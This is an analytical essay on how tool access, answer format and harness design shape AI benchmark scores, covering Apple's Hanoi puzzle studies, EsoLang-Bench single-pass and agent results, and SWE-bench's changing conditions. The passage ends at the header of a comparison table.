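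Lawsen's other experiment asked for a function in Lua, a small programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. Opus and Lawsen report "very high accuracy" from four models, each using fewer than 5,000 tokens, but give no figures and admit that they ran too few trials for a firm result. Only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had taken part in Apple's experiments. The test shows that some models could write down the method for a puzzle whose solution is far too long to list. It doesn't explain why the models Apple tested went wrong after 100 moves of a list that would have fitted.

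### Replications with shorter answers, Python and scratchpads

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and began each request from the position where the last one had ended. No single reply came near the output limit, and the model didn't have to remember a long history. It still failed consistently at around eight disks, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation. The model had to get all 255 moves right across the separate requests and got no feedback on mistakes, so accumulated or unnoticed errors could still make it fail. The team thinks the puzzle also exposed a real weakness in reasoning.

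The results for River Crossing were very different. The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with a boat for two, up to five with a boat for three, and any number with a larger boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, with up to 200 correct moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of puzzles, and a model's error rate on one puzzle won't predict its error rate on another.

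In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave four models extra help with Apple's puzzles and ran each test five times. In the Python condition, the model wrote a program, and the harness ran it and took the output as the answer. In the scratchpad condition, the model could spread its answer over up to five replies, and the harness passed the model's notes from one reply to the next.

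With Python, all four models solved Hanoi in five out of five attempts at every size up to 13 disks. Without tools, none had solved nine disks even once, and 13 would have been impossible because the list of moves takes about 82,000 tokens and the largest output limit among the four was 64,000. The scratchpad made almost no difference on Hanoi, but in Blocks World it raised DeepSeek-R1's score on problems with seven to eleven blocks from zero to three or four out of five. When the models wrote code and worked through it in their own reasoning instead of running it in Python, they again solved no Hanoi puzzles with more than seven disks.

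Two of the results need careful interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 with Python scored four out of five on River Crossing at every size, but Song and colleagues state that they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make the puzzles with seven to 13 pairs impossible. Either they used a larger boat than they describe or their grader accepted illegal crossings, so those scores are unreliable. On Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each colour, every model scored zero in every condition. A simple search program can solve the smaller boards instantly, so the failures came from the programs the models wrote or from the way the harness handled them.

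The Python scores also barely change with the size of the puzzle. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got one out of five on Blocks World at all six sizes. A program that works for three blocks usually works for 13, so making the puzzle bigger no longer makes the test much harder. A perfect score at six sizes is therefore much weaker evidence than six independent successes.

### What a recited program proves

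Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had a good reason for not accepting programs. Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the training data almost certainly contain many copies of the solution, and a model could recite one without understanding the puzzle. The researchers compare this to a mathematics exam that asks students to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so a student who uses software has shown very little. The researchers add that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps may also struggle to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

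Lawsen's Hanoi test can't distinguish a model that worked out the recursive method from one that remembered it. But the same doubt applies to a list of moves, because a model can also recite the solution for three or four disks. Requiring a thousand moves instead is a strange way to measure understanding. If a student explains integration perfectly but slips on the 600th of a thousand additions, the slip doesn't show a lack of understanding.

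A designer can change the puzzle so that reciting a known program won't solve it. Apple's team accepts that testing with tools is informative when the model has to put together a program that is not already well known. A Hanoi puzzle with an unusual starting position and an extra rule about which disks may touch would need a new program. If the model's program solves many such positions, the model has probably understood the rules, even if it could not have listed the moves itself.

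### Changing the answer and changing the tools

Lawsen's experiment changed what the models had to submit from a list of moves to a generator, a program that outputs that list. People often describe this as giving the models tools, but the models couldn't run the Lua function they wrote, see what it printed or correct it. Letting a model run code before it submits is a separate change, and a designer can make either one without the other.

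| | The model cannot run code before it submits | The model can run code before it submits |
|---|---|---|
| **It must submit the list of moves** | The test by Shojaee and colleagues. All four mechanisms apply. | The model can write a solver, run it and submit the moves. If it has to retype them, long lists still cause errors and may not fit. |
| **It may submit a program that prints the moves** | The Lua test by Opus and Lawsen and the Python condition of Song and colleagues. The length of the list hardly matters, but the model never sees its bugs. | Ordinary work with a coding agent. The model writes a program, runs it, repairs it and submits it. |

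The Python condition belongs in the bottom left because the program ran only once, after the model had finished, and the model never received the result. Although the system includes an interpreter, this is still a single-pass test for the model, except that its answer is a program.

The best evidence on what changes between the two rows comes from Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including sorting, arithmetic and finding routes through networks. The models solved 17.21% by reasoning in ordinary language. When they wrote a Python program and then reasoned through what it would print, they solved 17.37%, a difference well within the margin of error. When Python ran the same programs, the figure rose to 48.84%.

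Writing the method as code therefore made no measurable difference, but running the code made a large one. In 33.08% of cases, the model wrote a correct program, which gave the right answer when Python ran it, but reached a wrong answer when it worked through the program itself. The reverse happened in 1.61% of cases. The six models were small or old by 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer such errors on problems of this size. But a designer can usually make the problems longer until the same gap appears.

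In the top right cell, the score can also depend on how the harness accepts answers. Suppose a model runs a solver for 12 disks and the interpreter prints 4,095 moves. The model can submit that output directly if the harness accepts a file, but if the harness accepts only a typed reply, the model has to copy out every move and could again hit the output limit or make a mistake. Two designers could both say they tested Hanoi with Python and get very different scores for this reason alone.

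A designer who goes straight from Apple's test to a coding agent that submits a program changes both the model's access to tools and the form of its answer, and can't tell which change raised the score. Testing a third condition with only one of these changes would separate their effects. The distinction between tool access and answer form also matters when a model uses Python to generate Brainfuck.

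### When the model has to decide whether to run code

A model that has an interpreter doesn't always use it. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o multiplication problems and let it choose between running code and working in text. It solved the easy problems in text and the hardest ones with code. It made its mistakes on problems of intermediate difficulty, which it tried in text although they were slightly too hard to solve that way. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, switched to code at a lower difficulty and got every problem right.

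Ordering the models to write code didn't reliably help. In a game where the goal is to combine given numbers into an equation equal to 24, these prompts worked no better than prompts for text, and sometimes worse. Many of the programs stated a guess and checked it, when a few more lines could have searched every combination. Across 14 tasks and six models, no method of steering models between code and text was best overall. These models are now two years old, but the experiment shows why a tool-assisted score depends partly on a model's judgement about when to use the tool. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) found that standard models allowed to run code multiple times matched or beat reasoning models, which suggests that this judgement can help as much as long reasoning.

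An interpreter can also make almost no difference. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering calculations, offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini an interpreter on 450 problems. Claude Sonnet 5 used it on two thirds of them, but neither model's scores moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5 was already close to full marks, so it had few errors to fix. The models chose when to run code, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they had to. A ban on tools distorts a score most when a model knows the method but can't carry it out reliably, and on these problems the models could mostly carry it out without an interpreter.

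## The same 80 problems with and without tools

Sharma and Chopra tested models without tools on EsoLang-Bench by prompting them for programs, and Sharma and colleagues later gave the same problem statements to coding agents with tools. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting ("xhigh"), solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems in a single pass and 79 as an agent. The two tests differed in more than access to tools, so these scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the rise the tools caused.

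### What the models had to write

This Brainfuck program prints a capital A:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The first eight plus signs put 8 in the first memory cell. Each pass through the brackets adds 8 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first, so the loop stops after eight passes with 64 in the second cell. The last plus sign raises that to 65, the character code for A, and the full stop prints the letter.

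Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, and the interpreter can travel across it in four directions. It keeps numbers on a stack, a pile from which it always takes the most recent one first. This program adds two integers:

```
&&+.@
```

The interpreter starts at the left. Each `&` reads an integer, `+` replaces the two integers with their sum, `.` prints the sum and `@` ends the program. This is much easier than adding in Brainfuck, which has no command for reading or printing a whole number. But `.` also prints a space after the number, which the grader would reject, so a correct program has to print the digits one at a time.

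Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels, and used the same statements for every language. They assigned the levels from outlines of the algorithms before running any model. Easy problems include repeating a line of text and adding two integers, medium ones include factorials and a simple cipher, and hard ones include counting primes. The extra-hard problems need classical algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The best models solve all 80 in Python or JavaScript, so the difficulty in other languages comes from the language.

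The all-or-nothing grading can be harsh. The six test inputs for adding two integers are `5 7`, `-3 10`, `0 0`, `100 200`, `-50 -25` and `999 1`. A Brainfuck cell holds a number from 0 to 255, so a program that keeps each number in one cell and ignores minus signs can pass only two tests. One that handles large numbers but ignores minus signs can pass four. Both get the same score as an empty file. Sharma and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that partial credit can make runs that never produce a working program seem to be making progress.

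### Scores too low to compare

In the single-pass test on Brainfuck, four of the five models solved 2 problems each, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved none. The highest single-pass score in any of the five languages was 5 problems, by o4-mini on Befunge-98. The models solved only easy problems.

When Sharma and Chopra put three solved examples in the prompt, scores rose by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Examples can help more when a language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) reports that they raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, which derives from Python. Sharma and Chopra found that extra attempts didn't help much either. With eight answers per problem, GPT-5.4 solved 3 of the 80 Brainfuck problems at least once.

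The models could also revise a failed program up to five times. GPT-5.4 solved only 5 Brainfuck problems, even though it had access to the graded tests' expected outputs. A second model's comments on the errors worked no better than the raw test results.

These scores show a floor effect, where a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero and the scores can't distinguish between them. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 8.7% for 2 successes in 80, and 0% to 4.6% for none in 80. These intervals overlap, so the single-pass test gives no good reason to think that GPT-5.4 writes better Brainfuck than Kimi K2.5. When the two models worked as agents, their scores differed by 75 problems.

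Every model failed all 60 harder problems, so Sharma and Chopra could not use them to tell which model was better. They acknowledge that nearly all of the benchmark's power to separate models comes from the easy problems. To rank models without tools in a language like Brainfuck, a designer needs many more problems at or below that level, such as printing one character, copying a cell or adding two single digits. The near-zero scores are still informative for someone who only wants to know whether these models can write complete Brainfuck programs unaided.

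### Programs that write Brainfuck

In the agent study, each agent worked through all 80 problems in a fixed order, using one language. It kept the same folder throughout, so it could reuse code from earlier problems, but it couldn't return to a problem after finishing it. The harnesses were OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.4, Claude Code for the Claude models, and OpenCode for Kimi K2.5.

The best agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck. They wrote generators in Python that printed it for them. A generator might contain a function like this:

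```python
def go_to(cell):
    global here
    code.append(">" * (cell - here) + "<" * (here - cell))
    here = cell
```

The variable `here` holds the pointer's current position. When the agent calls `go_to(12)`, Python calculates how many arrows the program needs and adds them, so the agent no longer has to count them itself. The agent can build on this with functions that copy a cell, compare two cells or print a number.

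Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, including a five-character one that repeats a line. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it wrote a 1,884-character program by hand. That program failed, so Opus wrote a Python library that stores numbers digit by digit and tracks their signs. Opus used it to generate a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests, and used the same library for later problems. Nothing in the prompt suggested this approach.

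Sharma and colleagues then told the two best agents to write directly in the target language, without generators. On Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The choice of language for the generator mattered less. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

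The table puts the Brainfuck results from both studies together.

| Brainfuck test | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no feedback | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 5 of 80 (6.2%) | 0 of 80 |
| Agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 (36%) | Not tested |
| Agent that may write a generator | 79 of 80 (98.8%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

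GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems directly. Only 20 of the 80 are easy, so at least nine of the 29 were harder, even though the model could barely use Brainfuck in a single pass. When it could test and revise its work, it could therefore write more Brainfuck than its single-pass score suggested.

The last step in the table overstates the effect of generators alone, because the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' shell. Without a shell, an agent also can't write a script that runs its draft on 50 inputs, checks every output and counts the brackets. Some of the 50-problem difference may come from losing these checks. A cleaner experiment would keep the shell and reject any Brainfuck that a program had written, although that rule would be harder to enforce.

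### Doubts about which models took the first test

The first two rows of the table may not describe GPT-5.4. In the first version of their paper, dated March 10, 2026, Sharma and Chopra named three of the five models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. In the revised version, from May, they call them GPT-5.4 xhigh, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Yet all 30 of these models' scores with and without solved examples are identical in the two versions, as are the top model's scores with feedback.

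New models would almost certainly have changed at least a few of these numbers, so both versions probably report the same runs. If so, one set of model names is wrong. The descriptions of the prompt also differ. The single-pass prompt included test cases according to the first version, but the revised version says the models were never given any.

The score reported for GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck is similarly low in the experiment with eight answers per problem. If GPT-5.4 did produce those answers, the first row is about right whichever model produced it, but no similar result supports the second row.

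Kimi K2.5 has a similar problem. The agent study's list of settings gives its identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which matches the older name in the first version. Both Kimi rows may therefore describe the same model under the wrong name. The comparison would then be sound, but it would apply to an older model than the one named.

### Why Kimi gained so little

Kimi K2.5 is the only other model named in both studies. With tools, its score rose from 0 to 4 problems on Brainfuck, from 2 to 5 on Befunge-98 and from 1 to 2 on Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. Its only large gain was on Whitespace, where it rose from 0 to 25.

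The harness probably doesn't explain Kimi's low score. When Sharma and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Opus to OpenCode, where Kimi had run, neither model's score fell by more than two problems in any test. Chance isn't a good explanation either, since Kimi solved 4 Brainfuck problems in each of three sessions and GPT-5.4 solved 79, 78 and 79. Kimi had an interpreter, a shell and unlimited test runs, but it seldom produced a working program.

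A designer can't measure the benefit of tools for one model and assume others would gain as much. Tools raised GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score by 77 problems and Kimi's by 4, even though their single-pass scores were almost equal.

The agent test also has a floor effect on Brainfuck, where Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 problems and GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, too few to rank either against Kimi. Whitespace separates the three much better: Haiku solved 65 problems, GPT-5.4 mini 71 and Kimi 25. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus and GPT-5.4 solved every Whitespace problem, so that language can't separate the best agents. Reporting each language separately shows these limits, which an average over languages would hide.

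Sharma and colleagues present the wide spread of scores as an advantage. The same six agents' scores span 6.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, and 88.4 points on the average of the four EsoLang-Bench languages. A wide spread makes agents easier to rank, but it doesn't show that the ranking matters to anyone choosing an agent for ordinary Python work. The ranking is more relevant to a company whose agents have to learn an in-house language from its manual.

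### Helper code and extra test runs

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether weaker agents lacked the idea of writing a generator or the skill to build one. They gave three agents written advice based on Opus's work, including instructions to write a Python generator, store numbers as digits and test many inputs. They then added a folder of helper code to the advice. For Brainfuck, the folder contained functions for assigning cells, doing arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems.

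| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The Brainfuck results fit the researchers' conclusion that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use a generator library but couldn't build a good one. Haiku couldn't do much even with the library.

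The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. The helper folder for that language contained only a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. Even so, GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the folder, up from 15 without it. Perhaps a simulator that it could open, edit and call from its own Python scripts was more useful than a fixed command, or perhaps the simulator's code was a clearer description of the language than the guide. This result doesn't show that the agent needed ready-made generator code.

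Benchmark designers should record what is in the working folder. Sonnet had the same interpreter and number of submissions in each test, yet a few extra files increased its Brainfuck score more than fivefold. An agent that keeps its folder from one problem to the next can also create such files itself. In one recorded session, Opus solved a problem about least common multiples by combining multiplication code with the method it had used for greatest common divisors. The score of 79 therefore comes from a session in which each problem could make later ones easier, and an agent that started every problem with an empty folder might solve fewer.

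The researchers also capped the number of times an agent could run a draft on each problem at 3, 5, 15 or 30. Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the cap rose. Sonnet improved only on Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero at every cap. With a cap of 30, Opus solved more Brainfuck problems within the first three runs than at any later stage, though a few took as many as 19.

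The limit covered the harness's interpreter, but an agent with a shell can write another one in Python. The Befunge simulator in the helper folder came from Opus's earlier work, so Opus could evidently do this. Unless the researchers also prevented agents from writing their own interpreters, the experiment may understate how much agents depend on running code.

### How much of the rise comes from tools

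GPT-5.4's score rose by 77 problems between the first and last rows of the table. Allowing revisions added 3, turning the model into an agent added 24, and giving it generators and a shell added 50. These numbers don't measure the separate effects of three tools, because each step changed several things and the effect of one change can depend on the others. For example, a generator might help a lot or very little when the model can't run it first.

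Some of the other differences favoured the agents. Their two extra submissions per problem probably explain little on their own, because eight blind attempts solved only 3 problems. But the agents also received a pass count after each submission, which can help them correct their code. An agent that passes four of six tests on the addition problem, for example, might check whether its code handles negative numbers.

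The agents also had more room to write. Both studies capped a reply at 32,000 tokens, but the single-pass model got one reply and an agent got as many as it needed. Opus's generated program for multiplying two integers was 27,631 characters long. The problem may still have been solvable in one reply, because one token often covers several repeated symbols and a shorter program may exist. But if reasoning counted towards the cap, a model writing such a long program by hand could have run out of space.

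The language guides differed too. The agents' Brainfuck guide warned that numbers arrive as character codes and that the program must print them as digits, and called this the most common mistake. The pitfalls listed in the single-pass guide were unmatched brackets, moving the pointer too far left, endless loops and running out of input. A better guide might have prevented the vowel counter's mistake in a few programs.

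The two studies may have used different rules for Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra print a sample solution that they say passed their interpreter, and it sets a value with the line "You are 72." The guide that Sharma and colleagues gave the agents lists that line as invalid. GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 Shakespeare problems to solving 80, apparently without relying on generators. This increase would be excellent evidence that testing and revising code helps if it were clear that both graders accepted the same programs.

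In a control experiment, Sharma and colleagues replaced the agents' generous limits with three test runs and one submission per problem. Every agent's score fell, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of the repair loop that the best agents normally use.

Despite these differences, tools in the broad sense almost certainly account for most of the rise on Brainfuck, because more attempts and a better guide could hardly have raised the number of solved problems from 2 to 79. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from running code, how much from keeping files and how much from being allowed to write Python instead of Brainfuck.

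### The missing test

One more test would help answer that question. The model would write a generator in a single reply, without running it. The grader would then run the generator once and check the printed Brainfuck program on the six tests. Only the form of the answer would differ from the single-pass test. Neither study reports such a test. The experiment that limited test runs is no substitute, because its lowest limit was three.

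If GPT-5.4 solved 60 problems this way, its original single-pass score would mostly reflect the difficulty of writing thousands of symbols directly. If it solved only 5, most of the improvement with tools would come from testing and repair. A result in between seems most likely. A Python generator is much shorter than the program it prints, and models are good at Python. But in one recorded session, Opus's first generator for adding two integers passed only two of the six tests because it stored each number in a single cell and ignored signs. That generator would have scored zero in a single-pass test.

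The model would also have to write all its helper functions again for every problem. A designer could run a second version that included the helper code in the prompt. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the agents' advantage came from keeping a library from one problem to the next.

### Whitespace, from zero to 80

Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Writing S for a space, T for a tab and L for a line break, this program prints a capital A:

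```
SSSTSSSSSTL TLSS LLL
```

The gaps between the three groups only make the program easier to read. The first group puts 65 on the stack. It begins with two spaces for the command and a third for the positive sign. The number follows in binary, with spaces as zeros and tabs as ones, and ends with a line break. The second group prints the character, and the third ends the program.

No model solved a single Whitespace problem in the single-pass tests, and revisions didn't help. Sharma and Chopra considered two explanations. The first was tokenisation, the way a model's software divides text into tokens. They found that current models have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, the three characters that make up Whitespace code, and that these tokenisers can reproduce a correct program exactly. The second was the prompt, but the models added visible text even when told to output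 only those characters. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the failures were consistent with how little Whitespace code exists and how little reason companies have to train models on it.

The agents' results make this explanation look incomplete. Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.4 each solved all 80 Whitespace problems, although public code in the language was just as rare. The agents mostly learned what they needed from a short guide and from running programs. Before starting the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line Python program that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into invisible characters, so it never had to type a long series of spaces and tabs itself.

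The amount of public code doesn't fit the scores either. Sharma and Chopra counted 125 repositories tagged for Whitespace on GitHub and 86 for Befunge-98, yet the models did best on Befunge-98 and worst on Whitespace. Whitespace's invisible characters seem a more likely obstacle than its rarity alone.

The tokeniser check shows only that a model could output a correct program in principle. The model might still be unable to choose 500 invisible characters in a row reliably, and the harness might change a correct program before it reaches the interpreter. Many harnesses trim blank space from the start and end of a reply, which would ruin a program that begins with three spaces and ends with three line breaks. It is also unclear how the interpreter treats visible characters. In one appendix, Sharma and Chopra explain the failures by saying that it rejects them, but in another they say it ignores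 them. Even if it ignored letters, the spaces in an English introduction would still count as code.

The designer could separate these possibilities by letting the model answer with the letters S, T and L and having the grader convert them. The model would still have to use the right commands and design the whole program without feedback, but it would be working with visible characters. A sharp rise in scores would mean the original zero mostly reflected the answer format, whereas a lack of skill in the language would better explain scores that stayed at zero.

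The agent study can't answer this question, because its account of Whitespace is inconsistent. In the main text, Sharma and colleagues write that Whitespace programs are often short or structured enough to write directly, but in the appendices they write that these programs need a generator and that the best agents used one from the start. The perfect scores therefore show that agents can produce working Whitespace programs, but not that they can write them directly.

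### From genuine reasoning to unfamiliar languages

Sharma and Chopra originally presented the low scores as evidence that models' success at coding increasingly reflects memorisation. They wrote that success on EsoLang-Bench "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer". In the revised version, they kept "genuine reasoning" in the title, but the abstract now describes a study of unfamiliar programming languages. One listing for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has a different abstract, which presents the results as a limit on how models learn from examples in a prompt.

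The narrower claim is better. The revised paper also improves the comparison by testing the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, whereas the first abstract compared the scores with results on other benchmarks. The models' near-perfect scores in Python and JavaScript show that they know how to solve the problems but couldn't express the solutions in the benchmark's own languages in one attempt. A model that solved 2 problems without a shell solved 79 with one. If it was the same model, it is hard to treat the lower score as evidence against genuine reasoning.

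The original view is still defensible, because a generator lets the model return to Python, the language it has seen most. A score of 79 therefore doesn't prove that it can think in Brainfuck. The 29 problems that GPT-5.4 solved by writing Brainfuck directly are stronger evidence that it can, because it had no generator to use.

Another objection from readers of the March paper was that these languages are hard by design. Most programmers would also do badly at Brainfuck without an interpreter, and nobody would conclude that they had only memorised Python. People who can write Brainfuck usually test their programs as they go, as one of the benchmark's creators did when writing the reference solutions. The paper gives no scores for people working in a single pass.

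Some readers suggested using a practical but unpopular language, such as Ada, or inventing a new one. Either would help separate rarity from difficulty. Sharma and Chopra reply that models succeed at olympiad mathematics and other very hard tasks, so difficulty alone can't explain the collapse. But success at mathematics is weak evidence that a model can keep track of its position along a row of memory cells for thousands of symbols. Sharma and Chopra accept that a firm answer would require inventing a language and deliberately varying how much models are trained on it.

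The March study also tested two agents, GPT-5.2 in Codex and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, both with access to an interpreter. Their results were very different from those in June. Sharma and Chopra reported on the benchmark's website that Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems (13.8%), the highest score in any language. Agents did about twice as well as models that only received prompts, but Whitespace scores remained at zero in every test. The revised paper leaves these results out.

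Access to an interpreter wasn't enough to produce a high score in March. In June, newer models in the same two harnesses solved 79 and 64 Brainfuck problems. The newer models may be much better at this kind of work, but the set-up had also changed. The June instructions told agents to test every program thoroughly and to use all three submissions before giving up on a problem. Neither of the March agents appears in the June study, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed.

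GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better without tools. Sharma and Chopra scheduled an update for November 1, 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and new runs of every model. Private problems would also address a weakness in the agent test. The original tests are public, and the researchers relied on instructions to keep agents from searching the web for them. But new problems at the same four difficulty levels would not suit either kind of test well. With tools, GPT-5.4 has only one Brainfuck problem left to solve, so testing the best agents requires harder problems, while the single-pass test needs easier ones.

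## Defining the tool conditions and giving each its own track

In the EsoLang-Bench studies, models tested "with tools" also got a fuller language guide and extra submissions. A designer can avoid this confusion by describing the whole tool condition instead of labeling it "with tools" or "without tools". Results obtained under the same condition then form a track, and the designer ranks models only within a track.

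### Five conditions

A single-pass test is the simplest and cheapest. The designer fixes the prompt, the reasoning setting and the maximum reply length. The score supports a claim about what the model can write without outside help.

With several independent samples, the model answers the same prompt k times without seeing its earlier answers, so ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one. The designer also has to fix k and the rule that turns k answers into one result. If any correct answer counts, the score is pass@k, which describes the best of the model's answers. If the harness picks one answer before grading, the score describes the model and the selection method together. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on SWE-bench this way. According to a SWE-bench blog post (2025), OpenAI used Agentless, a system that retrieves relevant code, proposes many one-shot edits and chooses the best.

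In a test with a fixed number of feedback rounds, the harness runs the model's program, sends back a report and asks for a revision. The designer chooses what the report contains, which tests it covers and how many revisions the model gets. The score measures how well a model repairs code from that kind of report, but not whether it can find bugs itself. For example, if a model's vowel counter fails on two-digit counts but none of the reported tests has a line with ten or more vowels, the report won't reveal the bug. Total input grows faster than the number of rounds, because the model rereads the whole exchange each time. With a 3,000-token prompt, 2,000-token programs and 500-token reports, one answer needs 3,000 tokens of input, while an answer and four revisions need 40,000.

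A minimal shell harness gives every model the same prompt, command line and limits, and lets the model choose which commands to run. The score can be used to compare models as agents in that harness, including how well they choose what to test. The designer needs a fresh sandbox for every attempt, and the model makes many calls. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists an average cost of $1.29 per problem for Claude Opus 5, or about $645 for all 500 problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10 per problem.

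Finally, each model can run in its developer's own agent, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex for OpenAI's. The benchmark designer fixes the problems, sandbox, grader and budget, and the developer chooses the prompt and tools. The score describes a particular model in a particular version of an agent. Connecting each agent to the benchmark takes extra work, and a poor connection can ruin the result. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one.

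### Internet access and graded submissions

A designer can change internet access or the number of graded submissions without changing anything else, so each needs its own line in the specification.

A model with a shell can work offline, reach a short list of approved addresses or use the whole web. Disconnecting the sandbox doesn't always take the model offline, because some agents run their web searches outside it. When Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested a repaired version of a successor to SWE-bench in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they let the sandbox reach only the model's own address and also disabled web tools that run outside the sandbox. Going offline can handicap one harness more than another. For example, the open-source agent OpenCode downloads part of its search software on first use, so Liu and Han installed that part in advance.

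Extra submissions raise scores even if the model learns nothing from its failures. If each submission has an independent 60% chance of passing, a model solves 60% of the problems with one submission and 94% with three. Real gains from retrying without feedback are usually smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. The specification should also state what the grader returns after a failure, since even the number of tests passed is feedback.

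### SWE-bench from retrieved files to Bash Only

SWE-bench has kept the same name even though its tool conditions have changed several times. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The model must write a patch, a file listing the lines to change, and the grader applies it and runs the project's tests.

The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far too many for a prompt. The harness therefore picked files with a keyword search, and the model wrote its patch in a single pass, unable to look for other files or run anything. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the problems. The grader could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches to the code. The search was also a handicap, because in almost half of the cases, when it had room for 27,000 tokens, it missed every file that the human fix had changed. When the researchers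 supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

Much of the same team later let the model find the files itself. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a shell with extra commands for searching, viewing and editing code. The model's score on the full benchmark rose from 1.31% with retrieved files to 12.47%. On Lite, a subset of 300 problems, it solved 2.67% with retrieved files, 11% with an ordinary shell and 18% with SWE-agent, at average costs of $0.13, $1.46 and $1.67 per solved problem.

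Extra commands didn't always help. One version of the search command showed results one at a time, and agents tended to page through all of them, which used up their budget. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12% of the Lite problems with this command, compared with 15.7% with no special search command.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the human-checked subset of 500 problems. The subset's public leaderboard accepted whole systems of any design. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) examined 79 entries on it and 68 on the Lite leaderboard. The systems ranged from a single model following a fixed procedure to groups of cooperating agents, and submitters didn't have to disclose how they got their results. A higher place could therefore come from a better model, more attempts or better software. Since November 18, 2025, the Verified leaderboard has accepted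 only academic and research teams with open methods, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*.

The SWE-bench team explains on its Bash Only page that the benchmark was created mainly to compare models. Bash Only is a view of the leaderboard in which every model runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. The model writes a shell command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the record, and they repeat this until the model submits. The SWE-bench website's news list dates mini-SWE-agent to July 2025, when it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with 100 lines of Python. More elaborate agents typically scored about 70% at the time.

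On February 19, 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Bash Only score, 76.8%, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). By September 1, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent.

SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the best models, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on it. OpenAI abandoned it in February because it had faulty problems and models had seen answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that scores 97% must therefore have passed at least 67 of the faulty problems, which makes the top scores hard to trust as a measure of programming.

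### From elaborate agents to a plain shell

The table compares scores for the same model in a minimal shell and in a more elaborate agent. The first row comes from Yang and colleagues, the next two from Vals AI and the last from Liu and Han.

| Model and problems | Minimal shell | More elaborate agent |
|---|---|---|
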